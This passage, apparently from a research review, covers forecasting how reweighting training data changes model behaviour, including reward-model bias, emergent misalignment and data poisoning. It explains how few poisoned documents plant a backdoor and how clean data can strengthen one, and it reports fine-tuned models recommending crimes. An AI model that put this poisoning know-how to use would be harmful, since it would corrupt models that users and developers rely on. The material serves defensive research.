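In the example, changing the weights of examples 1 and 4 in opposite directions moves the two refusal rates together, and doing the same with examples 2 and 3 moves them apart. The singular values of X, 6 for the first pattern and 2 for the second, measure how strongly the observables respond to each pattern of weights. The pseudo-inverse divides by the singular value, so a pattern with a weak response needs large changes in the weights.

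Suppose examples 2 and 3 hardly distinguish the two refusal rates, with susceptibilities of ±0.1 instead of ±1. The smaller singular value drops to 0.2, and the same target now needs s₂ = 2.5 and s₃ = −2.5. Sampling errors of 0.15, which are small compared with the matrix's largest entries of 3, could flip the signs of all four small entries, so that 0.1 is measured as −0.05 and −0.1 as 0.05. The formula would then give s₂ = −5 and s₃ = 5. Training with those weights would *lower* refusals of harmful requests by half a point and raise refusals of harmless questions by 1.5 points.

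Elliott and Murfet explain that, in general, an error of size δ in the matrix produces an error of about δ/σ² in the part of the pseudo-inverse that belongs to a singular value σ. The problem is worse when the target is unreachable. In the arithmetic example, one singular value is exactly zero, and the pseudo-inverse leaves out its pattern. Sampling noise would make that singular value slightly positive, and the formula would then produce enormous weights that appear to reach the target exactly.

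The remedy is ridge regularisation, which adds a positive number λ to the diagonal before inverting:

s = Xᵀ(XXᵀ + λI)⁻¹d.

The ridge inverse replaces each factor 1/σ with σ/(σ² + λ), which is never larger than 1/(2√λ). With λ = 1, the factor for σ = 6 barely changes, from 0.167 to 0.162, while the factor for σ = 0.2 falls from 5 to 0.19. Elliott and Murfet report that, for any fixed λ, the ridge inverse of the sampled matrix converges to the ridge inverse of the true matrix, whereas the pseudo-inverse of the sampled matrix may not converge to the pseudo-inverse of the true matrix.

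The drawback of ridge regularisation is bias. Even with a perfectly measured matrix, the ridge weights would raise refusals of harmful requests by 0.51 points and of harmless questions by 0.47, instead of the intended 1 and 0, so they largely fail to separate the two. Wang and colleagues used the plain pseudo-inverse for their reward model and did not investigate whether ridge regularisation would have changed the results.

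### Promoting and suppressing the induction circuit

Wang and Murfet first applied patterning to the small transformer that Baker and colleagues had studied, in which the second-strongest pattern of susceptibilities matched the induction circuit. They used the contributions of the 16 attention heads to the loss as observables. When the target is a single pattern across the heads, the pseudo-inverse returns the matching pattern across the tokens, up to an overall scale. This avoids the amplification of errors between strong and weak patterns.

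They scored every training token on this pattern. Most tokens with strongly negative scores continued a repeated sequence. Tokens scoring below −2 received a weight of a, tokens scoring above 0 kept a weight of 1, and between those scores the weight changed gradually from a to 1. For each of a = 0, 1, 2 and 4, they trained four new models for up to about 20,000 steps.

With a = 0, induction heads almost entirely failed to form. With a = 2 or 4, they formed earlier and attended more strongly to the right place in the repeated text. Models trained with ordinary weights typically had one induction head and sometimes two, whereas those with a = 4 often had three. Setting a = 0 also had effects beyond the circuit, changing the heads' susceptibilities to word endings, numbers and opening brackets, and it gave the highest loss on the original data.

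These changes all went in the forecast direction, but someone who knew what the circuit does could have guessed that removing repeated sequences from the loss would stop a model from learning to continue them. The measurement identified the relevant tokens automatically, using about 500 times as much compute as training the model once. The experiment does not test the forecast size of the change, because Wang and Murfet chose the values of *a* by hand.

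### Choosing between two rules for parentheses

The second experiment is a harder test because the right intervention is not obvious. A transformer reads a sequence of up to 40 parentheses and predicts whether they are correctly nested, as in (()()). The training data leave out sequences such as ))((, which have equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses but are not correctly nested. A model can therefore fit the training data perfectly either by checking the nesting or by just comparing the two counts. The omitted sequences show which rule a model has learned, because only a counting model accepts them.

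The observables here were the local learning coefficients of the two solutions. When two solutions have equal loss, the posterior favours the one with the lower coefficient, because more of the nearby weight settings have almost the same loss. To leading order, a difference of Δ in the coefficients multiplies the odds by n^Δ, where n is the number of training sequences. With 200,000 sequences, a difference of 0.5 gives odds of about 450 to 1. Raising the coefficient of the counting solution should make nesting models more common, if the posterior roughly predicts which solution ordinary training reaches.

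If the two rows of X have equal sums of squares, the pseudo-inverse reduces to a simple rule, which is to weight each sequence by the difference between its two susceptibilities. Wang and Murfet measured 1,024 sequences on 30 trained models. They then compared the three models that best fitted the nesting rule with the three that best fitted the counting rule. Two kinds of sequence stood out:

- "Almost nested" sequences are correct except for two extra closing parentheses at the end. More of them should raise the coefficient of the nesting solution.
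- "Almost equal" sequences have counts that differ by two, and closing parentheses tend to run ahead of opening ones. More of them should raise the coefficient of the counting solution.

The researchers generated thousands of new sequences of each kind and used each kind to build a modified training set. They then trained 100 models on each modified set and 100 on the original data. The new sequences made up 18% of the almost-nested dataset and about a third of the almost-equal one. Models trained on the original data classified an average of 31% of the omitted sequences correctly. As intended, the average fell to 0.4% with the almost-nested sequences, where all 100 models learned to count, and rose to 49.7% with the almost-equal sequences.

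But only one of them happened as forecast. Wang and Murfet measured the coefficients again on the modified datasets, using 15 of the original models. The almost-nested data raised the coefficient of the nesting solution and left that of the counting solution nearly unchanged, as intended. The almost-equal data was forecast to raise the coefficient of the counting solution, but lowered it. The intervention still worked because the nesting solution's coefficient fell further, so the gap between the two moved in the intended direction. Wang and Murfet suggest that the changes to the data may have been too large for a first-order forecast.

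### Removing a style bias from a reward model

A reward model scores answers, and the difference between two answers' scores determines the predicted probability that people would prefer the first. It is trained on pairs of answers in which one was preferred. Wang and colleagues note that the longer answer is preferred in 56% to 63% of pairs across open datasets, and that reward models amplify this mild imbalance into a strong bias toward longer answers. They tried to weaken this bias in a reward model built from Gemma 2 9B Instruct, a Google chat model, and trained on 74,508 pairs from the public Skywork dataset.

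They defined the bias with RM-Bench, a benchmark that pairs correct and incorrect answers written in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting. The correct answer has the more elaborate style in the Easy split, the incorrect answer does in the Hard split, and the styles match in the Normal split. The original model chose correctly on 87.6% of Easy pairs, 70.6% of Normal pairs and 42.4% of Hard pairs, which is worse than guessing.

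The three observables were the average losses on these splits. The target was (2, −1, −2), meaning a higher Easy loss and lower Normal and Hard losses, and α was 250. The target included a higher Easy loss only because style helps the model on that split, and a model that relies less on style loses some of that help. The resulting weights had a mean just below 1 and a standard deviation of 0.56.

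After retraining with five random seeds, average accuracy was 73.6% on Easy, 69.1% on Normal and 56.6% on Hard. The gap between Easy and Hard shrank from 45 points to 17. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so the model became less biased but no better at judging answers. On RewardBench 2, a separate benchmark, accuracy fell by 1.4 points.

A gain of 14.2 points on Hard is large, but other methods come close. SteerRM, which suppresses formatting features inside a reward model, gained up to 13.2 points on a different model without retraining. Length bias is also relatively easy to correct. *One Bias After Another* (2026) finds that simple corrections work for length but not for sycophancy or for a reward model's bias toward the writing style of particular language models.

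Wang and colleagues also checked whether a crude rule based on length would do as well. Their weights correlated only weakly with the difference in word count (−0.23). A rule that set the weights from word count alone raised Hard accuracy by 30 points, but lowered Easy accuracy by 41 and RewardBench 2 accuracy by 9.4. For each point gained on Hard, it lost more than twice as much on RewardBench 2 as patterning did. But they ran this baseline only once, at a strength that clearly overshot, and they acknowledge that a gentler version might do better, so the comparison does not establish that the susceptibilities were necessary.

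### A side effect outside the target

Changes in accuracy vary widely between kinds of question, which the averages don't show. The table gives these changes, in percentage points, for this target and for a more detailed one with 15 observables.

| Kind of question | Easy, 3 observables | Hard, 3 observables | Easy, 15 observables | Hard, 15 observables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | −25.0 | +36.0 | −2.0 | +12.1 |
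| Code | +0.2 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +2.1 |
| Mathematics | −11.4 | +13.7 | −17.2 | +22.7 |
| Harmful requests | −6.3 | +2.9 | −0.9 | +0.8 |
| Harmless requests that sound harmful | −44.1 | +14.2 | −1.7 | +9.8 |
| Overall | −14.0 | +14.2 | −5.6 | +10.2 |

The worst result was on harmless requests that sound harmful, such as a question about killing an enemy in a video game. RM-Bench calls this category safety-response. Each pair has a helpful answer, which is correct, and a refusal. On the Easy pairs, accuracy fell from 96.3% to 52.2%, so the reward model scored the refusal higher almost half the time. Training a chatbot with this reward model would do much less to encourage it to answer such questions.

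To find the cause, Wang and colleagues looked for similar pairs in the training data. They found 2,112, less than 3% of the data, in which a helpful answer was preferred to a refusal less than half its length. These pairs had an average weight of only 0.27. Pairs with a similar difference in length but no refusal averaged 0.56, so length accounted for roughly 60% of the reduction in weight. When the researchers reset the 2,112 weights to 1 and retrained, the fall on the Easy pairs shrank by about two-thirds, from 44.1 points to 13.3. The overall gain on Hard was 14.6 points, slightly more than before.

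This result was consistent with the target, which was a higher *average* Easy loss. These questions contribute to that average, but no observable tracked them separately. The pseudo-inverse doesn't control how a change is spread within an average, or anything else without a row in the matrix. A developer could still have checked for the problem before retraining by giving the safety questions their own row and multiplying it by the chosen weights. This forecasts their loss without new samples of the network's weights.

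Wang and colleagues added such rows in their second target, which had a separate Easy, Normal and Hard loss for each of the five kinds of question. This almost eliminated the fall on harmless requests, and overall accuracy on RM-Bench rose by 1.7 points. But accuracy on RewardBench 2, which had no row in the matrix, fell by 4.3 points instead of 1.4. More rows protect the behaviours the developer thinks to list, but they also require larger changes in the weights, whose standard deviation rose from 0.56 to 0.92.

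### A useful direction, but not a reliable size

The product αβ, which multiplies the target in the forecast, was about 1.0 for the first target, so the formula predicted that the Hard loss would fall by 2. A loss cannot be negative, so this is possible only if it starts above 2, and a model that guesses at random has a loss of just 0.69. The predicted change is far too large for a linear forecast to be reliable. Wang and colleagues therefore claim only that the formula gives a useful *direction* for changing the weights. They describe its success at this strength as an empirical finding, not a consequence of the theory.

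Their results for another target, (4, −1, −2) with α = 100, allow a rough check on size:

| Split | Forecast change in loss, first target | Change in accuracy | Forecast change in loss, other target | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | +2.0 | −14.0 | +1.6 | −6.8 |
| Normal | −1.0 | −1.5 | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| Hard | −2.0 | +14.2 | −0.8 | +9.2 |

The other target specified twice as large a change on Easy as on Hard, yet accuracy changed less on Easy. Both targets specified a lower Normal loss, but Normal accuracy fell slightly instead of rising. The target with 15 observables also specified twice as large a change on code as on mathematics, but Hard accuracy rose by 2.1 points on code and 22.7 on mathematics. These comparisons are rough because accuracy and loss are different measures, but they give no evidence that the forecast sizes were right, even relative to one another.

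The retraining also departed from the formula in its handling of negative weights, which mean that the model should be trained to do worse on a pair. For the first target, 5.3% of the weights were negative, and for the target with 15 observables, 18.1% were. For these pairs, Wang and colleagues swapped the preferred and rejected answers and used a positive weight of the same size. This pushes the model in the intended direction, but not with the strength given by the formula. If the model gives the originally preferred answer a probability of 0.9, the push is nine times as strong as it should be under the formula, and if the probability is 0.1, it is one ninth as strong.

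Even the evidence about direction depends partly on tuning. Wang and colleagues tried several targets and strengths and selected among them using RM-Bench and RewardBench 2, so neither benchmark was a fully independent test. RM-Bench also supplied the observables. Averaging over five seeds guards against a lucky run, but not against selecting a target and strength that happen to suit these benchmarks.

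### Using the weights on other models

Wang and colleagues also used the weights from Gemma 2 9B to train three other reward models, without measuring new susceptibilities. The table shows the changes, in percentage points, in accuracy for the target with three observables.

| Model | Easy | Hard | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B (source of the weights) | −14.0 | +14.2 | −1.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B | −17.7 | +16.0 | −3.2 |
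| Gemma 2 27B | −16.0 | +13.6 | −2.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −2.1 | +2.8 | −0.6 |

The weights worked about as well on the other Gemma models as on the one that produced them. They must therefore capture something about the preference pairs that does not depend on the fluctuations around one set of trained parameters. Patterning could then take much less compute, since a developer could measure a small model and use the results to train a larger one.

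The information seems to depend partly on the model, however, because the same weights had little effect on Llama. Llama gained 2.8 points on Hard with a standard error of 1.6, so the improvement may not be real. It started with a similar bias, at 86.2% on Easy and 46.6% on Hard, so it had plenty of room to improve more.

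## What is known for safety fine-tuning and poisoning

A search in December 2026 found no study that forecast the effect of safety fine-tuning or data poisoning from posterior fluctuations and then checked the forecast by training. The available evidence comes from forecasts based on gradients and from uses of posterior fluctuations that don't include a forecast. Patterning passed a check by retraining, but the check was on parentheses and reward models. Wang and Murfet also call it a hypothesis that ordinary training finds the solutions the posterior favours.

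### The closest experiment

*From Reweighting to Rewriting* tested classical influence scores on safety refusal. The researchers used EK-FAC to rank the fine-tuning examples of OLMo2-7B, an open language model, by how much each should raise the probability of a set of refusals. They then took 2.5% of the data from either end of the ranking, doubled its weight or deleted it, and retrained with the examples in the same order. Doubling the weight is a data shift of about 2.4%.

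The table gives the resulting scores on HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, where a higher score means a safer model. The model trained on the unchanged data scored 0.841.

| Examples changed | Weight doubled | Deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast to strengthen refusal | 0.816 | 0.825 |
| Forecast to weaken refusal | 0.863 | 0.825 |
| Chosen at random | 0.853 | 0.806 |

Doubling the weight of the examples that should have strengthened refusal made the model slightly less safe, and doubling it for the others made the model slightly safer. Changing random examples moved the score about as much, so these differences are probably mostly noise. Results were similarly inconsistent in four models when the target was abstention (declining to answer questions nobody can answer). The effect also didn't grow steadily with the weight.

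Rewriting the selected examples worked much better. The researchers kept each prompt and replaced its response with a refusal. On a set of harmful jailbreak prompts, the safety score rose from 0.792 to 0.880 when they rewrote the examples that were forecast to strengthen refusal, but only to 0.795 when they rewrote random ones. The model also refused many more harmless prompts. Its score on XSTest, which tests for this, fell from 0.516 to 0.252.

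In the abstention experiments, the researchers sampled the local posterior at checkpoints throughout fine-tuning, with nβ = 1,000 and γ = 1,000. Across these samples, the loss on the rewritten responses correlated more strongly with the loss on the target abstentions than the loss on the original responses did. Retraining on the rewritten responses then raised abstention. OLMo2-7B went from abstaining on 47% of unanswerable questions to about 60% or 63%, depending on which end of the ranking the researchers rewrote.

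Replacing 2.5% of the responses is a data shift, so the researchers could have used the same samples to make a proper forecast. But they used them only as a diagnostic and reported correlations, which don't give the size of the effect. The direction was also easy to guess, since training a model to abstain should make it abstain more.

### Forecasts of emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that appears after a model is trained on a narrow kind of bad example. In the best-known case, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and it began to praise dictators and recommend crimes when asked unrelated questions. Presenting the same code as material for a security course removed most of the effect. This case is a hard test for any forecasting method because the two datasets are nearly identical and neither contains the broad misbehaviour.

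The July 2026 study *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* tried to forecast the effect of fine-tuning from the first training step. It tested a chat model with 14 billion weights on 75 groups of prompts unrelated to code. For each prompt, it measured a margin, the log-probability of a fixed misaligned answer minus that of an aligned answer of similar length. The forecast was the inner product of the margin's gradient with Adam's first step on the new data. Across the groups, this forecast correlated at 0.77 to 0.80 with how far the margins later moved in runs of up to 375 steps.

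That correlation overstates how useful the forecasts are to a developer. The forecasts for insecure code and for the security-course version had a correlation of 0.99 with each other, so they mostly identified prompts whose margins move easily whatever the training data. Insecure code pushed the margins harder, but the difference was only about 7% of the shared push. Per unit of gradient length, ordinary chat data pushed the margins towards misalignment more than insecure code did, so a developer who compared datasets by this measure could have rejected the harmless chat data.

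The forecast also did not predict the size of the change after a longer run. The movement per unit of forecast grew by about 2% between step 20 and step 375, but it would have grown many times over if the first step's effect had simply accumulated.

The small contrast between the two datasets disappeared when the models wrote freely. The original model gave no misaligned answers. A judge model marked 1.8% to 5.2% of answers as misaligned after training on insecure code and 4.5% to 8.0% after training on the security-course version, the opposite of the expected order.

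Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, found that misalignment appears late in fine-tuning. They trained 12 open models with up to 671 billion weights on insecure and secure code, using two random seeds for each. Only two models, both with more than 200 billion weights, became more misaligned on insecure code with both seeds. In the seven runs where misalignment appeared, the last checkpoint without a significant difference came between steps 8 and 36 of about 40. By then, the model had learned 93% of the coding task on average. This suggests that a forecast needs to take the length of the run into account, since one run can end before misalignment appears and another run on the same data can end after it.

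However, each evaluation used only 720 sampled answers, so a very small rise could have gone undetected despite the lack of a significant difference. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that in most runs misalignment grew more gradually, rising steadily as the training loss fell.

Zhang and colleagues also predicted which questions would get misaligned answers. They used the model's internal activations on each question before fine-tuning to predict the alignment scores afterwards. The predictions explained 20% to 50% of the variation in scores between held-out questions. But they fitted the predictor to scores from already fine-tuned models, so a developer would have to run the fine-tuning before they could use this method to predict scores for new questions.

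The effect of fine-tuning also depends heavily on the model. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) ranks eight open models by "susceptibility", which in that paper means the average rise in bad behaviour after fine-tuning, not a covariance. The values cover almost the whole possible range, and one model's misalignment rate barely moved, from 0.135 to 0.137. A forecast from each model's own loss fluctuations could in principle capture such differences.

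The posterior forecast depends on the model, the data and the sampler's settings, so it is the same for every optimiser. In a LessWrong post on optimiser choice, Jason, working with Patrick Leask and Lev McKinney, reports that the optimiser strongly affects emergent misalignment while model size and family barely matter. If the claim about optimisers is right, the forecast has a serious gap. The claim about size conflicts with Schreiber and Goldstein's results.

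### Why a loss forecast can miss sampled behaviour

The loss on each token measures how well the model predicts it given the earlier tokens of the answer, but when the model generates an answer, it has to produce those earlier tokens itself. A forecast can therefore be right about the loss on a harmful answer but provide almost no information about how often the model gives harmful answers.

Suppose a harmful answer has 50 tokens, and the first token decides whether the model complies or refuses. That first token has a probability of 0.001, so its loss is 6.9, and each later token has a loss of 1. The average loss is 1.12. The table compares two ways fine-tuning might lower this average.

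| | Average loss | Chance of complying |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 1.12 | 0.1% |
| Loss on each later token halves | 0.63 | 0.1% |
| First token's probability rises to 0.1 | 1.03 | 10% |

The first change reduces the average loss by 44% without changing the behaviour, while the second reduces it by only 8% but makes compliance a hundred times as common.

*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Chen and Dong, 2026) derives a general formula for how the probability of an aligned answer responds to a small change in the model's next-token preferences. The effect of each change is proportional to the probability that the model reaches that point in the answer, and to p(1−p), where p is the probability that the answer will turn out aligned from there. Because p(1−p) is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but only about 0.001 when p is 0.999, a well-aligned model's preferences can change considerably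 before its sampled answers do.

This could make a steady process look like a sudden one. Suppose the log-odds of a misaligned answer start at −8 and rise by 0.2 at every step:

| Step | Log-odds | Misaligned answers | Expected number in 720 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −8 | 0.03% | 0.2 |
| 8 | −6.4 | 0.17% | 1.2 |
| 20 | −4 | 1.8% | 13 |
| 30 | −2 | 12% | 86 |
| 40 | 0 | 50% | 360 |

An evaluation with 720 answers would show almost no misalignment at step 8 and a badly misaligned model at step 40, even though the log-odds rose at a constant rate throughout. This could explain the late onset that Schreiber and Goldstein reported, even if fine-tuning pushed their models towards misalignment from the first step. Nobody has tested this explanation on their models.

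In the same example, a linear forecast of the *rate* made at step 0 gives 0.3% at step 40, when the true rate is 50%. Forecasting the log-odds linearly and then converting to a rate gives exactly 50%. It is therefore safer to forecast log-odds for rare behaviours.

The fluctuation–response identity applies to sampled behaviour, because the probability of a misaligned answer is a function of the weights, but this probability is hard to measure when the behaviour is rare. If it occurs once in 10,000 answers, ten answers from each of 400 disturbed copies will probably include no case of it, which leaves nothing to correlate with the loss difference. The July 2026 study avoided this problem by scoring fixed misaligned answers, but those scores measure something other than behaviour.

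Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, built an observable from sampled answers. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, sampled ten answers to each of 44 questions, and had a judge model score the answers. They subtracted each question's average score from the scores of its answers, then weighted the gradient of each answer's log-probability by the result. The weighted sum gives the direction in weight space that makes bad answers more probable and good ones less probable. They used it to compute influence scores for the training examples.

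The researchers checked the scores by retraining, with 12 runs for each filtered dataset. Models trained on the full dataset gave misaligned answers about 45% of the time. Removing a random 20% of the examples made almost no difference. Removing the 20% with the highest scores lowered the rate to about 40%, and removing the 20% with the lowest scores raised it to almost 55%. When the researchers trained on separate tenths of the data instead, the highest-scoring tenth gave a rate about 20 percentage points higher than a random tenth, and the lowest-scoring tenth gave a rate about 20 points lower.

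This is the best evidence that first-order scores can rank examples by their effect on misaligned behaviour, but the scores came from a model that was already misaligned. Before fine-tuning, nearly all the model's answers to these questions would have been good, so its weights would have contained little information about how to produce bad ones. The experiment also shows that the response is far from linear, since training on a random 5% of the examples gave a slightly higher misalignment rate than training on all of them.

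*Concept Influence* (2026) used the same kind of retraining check for two traits, "evil" and sycophancy, and also found that bad examples of the same type differ in their effects. Results are less encouraging for ordinary fine-tuning data. In a July 2026 post on the Alignment Forum, Rosser and Lee tried many standard attribution methods on OLMo's fine-tuning data to find the examples responsible for habits such as using bold formatting or presenting both sides of an issue. Removing those examples often had very little effect, perhaps because so many examples support such a habit that the model can still learn it from the rest.

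### Poisoning by count or by fraction

Data poisoning means planting examples in a model's training data to change its behaviour. The aim is often a *backdoor*, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Researchers used to describe the strength of such an attack by the fraction of the data that was poisoned, which suggested that larger datasets would be better protected.

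Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of poisoned documents matters, rather than their share of the training data. They trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion weights from scratch, giving each about 20 tokens of text per weight. For models of every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to make them produce gibberish when the trigger appeared in their input, but 100 were not. The 250 documents were 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest's. Fine-tuning an 8-billion-weight chat model showed the same pattern. Anthropic, which took part in the study, notes that it concerned simple backdoors with low-stakes behaviours.

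A quadratic model shows when a first-order forecast would depend on the count. Consider one direction in weight space, with w measured from the trained weights. The clean loss is λw²/2, and the loss on the poisoned examples falls with slope g as w increases. In the local posterior, w has variance 1/(nβλ + γ). Let φ be the amount by which the poisoned loss falls, which is gw. Then Cov(φ, ΔL) is −g² times that variance, and the rule −h · nβ · Cov(φ, ΔL) gives

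response = nβh · g²/(nβλ + γ).

If there are k poisoned examples among n, the data shift h is k/n, so nh = k. There are two limiting cases:

- Where clean data constrain the weights, nβλ is much larger than γ, and the response is close to h · g²/λ. It follows the poisoned fraction.
- Where clean data leave the weights free, λ is zero, and the response is βk · g²/γ. It follows the poisoned count, and adding clean data changes nothing.

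The table shows the response to 250 poisoned examples with g = 1, β = 1 and γ = 1,000.

| Curvature λ | 1 million examples | 20 million examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00025 | 0.0000125 |
| 0.001 | 0.125 | 0.012 |
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A trigger that never occurs in clean text could plausibly act through the last kind of direction, because clean examples don't train the model to respond to it in any particular way. This would explain why the number of poisoned examples matters in Souly and colleagues' experiments. The link is an inference, because they trained from random starting weights and didn't measure curvature or a posterior.

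This rule has the advantage of not depending on the posterior. For a single pass through the data, the finite-time formula gives the same rule along a flat direction, because the number of steps grows in proportion to n while h shrinks.

Two of Souly and colleagues' results fit less neatly. If the response were linear, 100 documents should have had 40% of the effect of 250, but the attack with 100 failed. This may be because sampled behaviour depends nonlinearly on loss, or the response itself may undergo a transition. The backdoor also weakened slowly when they continued training a poisoned model on clean data alone. Clean training would not have weakened a backdoor that lay along a perfectly flat direction, so the directions involved must have had at least a little curvature.

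The count rule holds only if β and γ stay fixed while n grows. But researchers who run the sampler, including Kreer and colleagues, usually tune nβ as a single number. If a developer keeps nβ at 30 for every dataset, the formula depends on the poisoned fraction in all directions, and the forecast response to 250 poisoned documents will shrink as the dataset grows, which would give false reassurance about large datasets.

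### When clean data strengthen the poison

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found cases where clean data strengthen the effect of poisoned examples. In the quadratic model, clean data can only weaken that effect or leave it unchanged. In one experiment, a model fine-tuned on 5,000 poisoned examples alone never showed the hidden behaviour. When the researchers added 100,000 clean examples of the same kind of task, without the trigger, the model showed the behaviour in 72% of its answers to prompts containing the trigger. With the total fixed at 30,000 examples, the effect peaked at 59% when 30% of the examples were poisoned, and disappeared when all of them were. The effect still required a minimum number of poisoned examples.

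The effect extends to misalignment. The researchers fine-tuned a model on examples of cheating at tasks, under a system prompt that asked it to cheat. Under that prompt, the model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 6.7% of the time. Diluting the cheating examples with honest ones raised the rate to 15.7%.

Clarke and colleagues explain this with a regression model, which can be illustrated with two weights. The weight u is the model's tendency to show the behaviour whenever it does the task, and v is its tendency to show it whenever the trigger is present. Both start at zero. Each poisoned example contains the task and the trigger and has loss (3u + v − 1)²/2. Each clean example contains only the task and has loss (3u)²/2. Because of the factor of 3, u needs to move less than v to fit the poisoned examples, so the pull towards the starting weights favours changing u.

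With β = 1, γ = 1,000, and 5,000 poisoned examples but no clean ones, the best fit has v = 0.10. The behaviour then depends almost entirely on the task, so the trigger has little effect on other questions. Adding 100,000 clean examples forces u close to zero and raises v to 0.83.

A first-order forecast misses this because it treats each poisoned example as if the others had not already changed the model. It gives v = k/γ = 5 for any number of clean examples, and without clean examples it would be accurate to within about 10% only for 10 or fewer poisoned examples. Poisoned examples stop changing v once u has moved far enough to fit them, and clean data keep u from moving that far. A developer who tests a suspicious batch of data by itself may therefore find it harmless, and still get a backdoor after mixing it with clean data.

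### Detecting backdoored inputs

Posterior fluctuations have had more success in detecting backdoors after training. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) starts with a trained model that may have a backdoor and a small set of trusted inputs that the model handles normally. The method draws samples from the local posterior around the model's weights and records the losses on the trusted inputs. For each new input, it also records the loss on the answer the trained model gave. If this loss rises and falls with the trusted losses across the samples, the model is probably handling the input normally. A weak correlation suggests that the model reached its answer through a different mechanism, such as a backdoor.

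Their explanation relies on the same flat directions as the count rule. To go unnoticed, a backdoor has to leave the model's performance on clean inputs intact, so it should depend mostly on directions in which the clean loss is flat, whereas normal answers depend on steep ones. Where the loss is roughly quadratic, movements along different curvature directions are uncorrelated in the posterior, so the backdoor loss and the clean loss vary almost independently.

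Keenan and colleagues tested defences on 25 combinations of dataset and attack, using image classifiers with 5% of their training data poisoned. They scored each defence on how well it blocked the attack and preserved accuracy on clean images, with 1 for a perfect defence and 0.5 for doing nothing. Their best method for checking inputs one at a time averaged 0.93, against 0.83 for the best existing defence. With only 0.1% of the data poisoned, it averaged 0.63, against 0.59 for the best alternative, so every method largely missed the rarer poison. These scores are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose the threshold that gave each detector its best result.

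In language models, the method scored a backdoored input as more suspicious than a normal one in at least 98% of random pairs. This held even for a model trained to hide its backdoor from detectors that examine internal activations. The best of those detectors reached 91% on that model.

Detection is easier than forecasting because the sampler starts from weights that already contain the backdoor and only has to separate two groups of inputs. Keenan and colleagues also use correlations, so their results do not test the scale that a forecast needs. A forecast would also have to start from the clean model, which has no backdoor to find. That model probably handles an input containing the future trigger much like any other, so a normal correlation there would not show that the data are safe. The results do support the sampler, which picked up differences along flat directions at practical settings.

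Other methods also work only once training is over. *f-INE* (2025) traces a changed behaviour back to the training data. In one test, poisoned instructions had made a model more negative about a politician, and more than 60% of them were among the 20% of examples with the highest influence scores. Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, train models to describe how their own safety has changed. For this, they compared 213 publicly available fine-tuned models with their original versions on 1,523 safety prompts. Where the training data for those models are also public, researchers could use the same measurements to test forecasts made from the original models.
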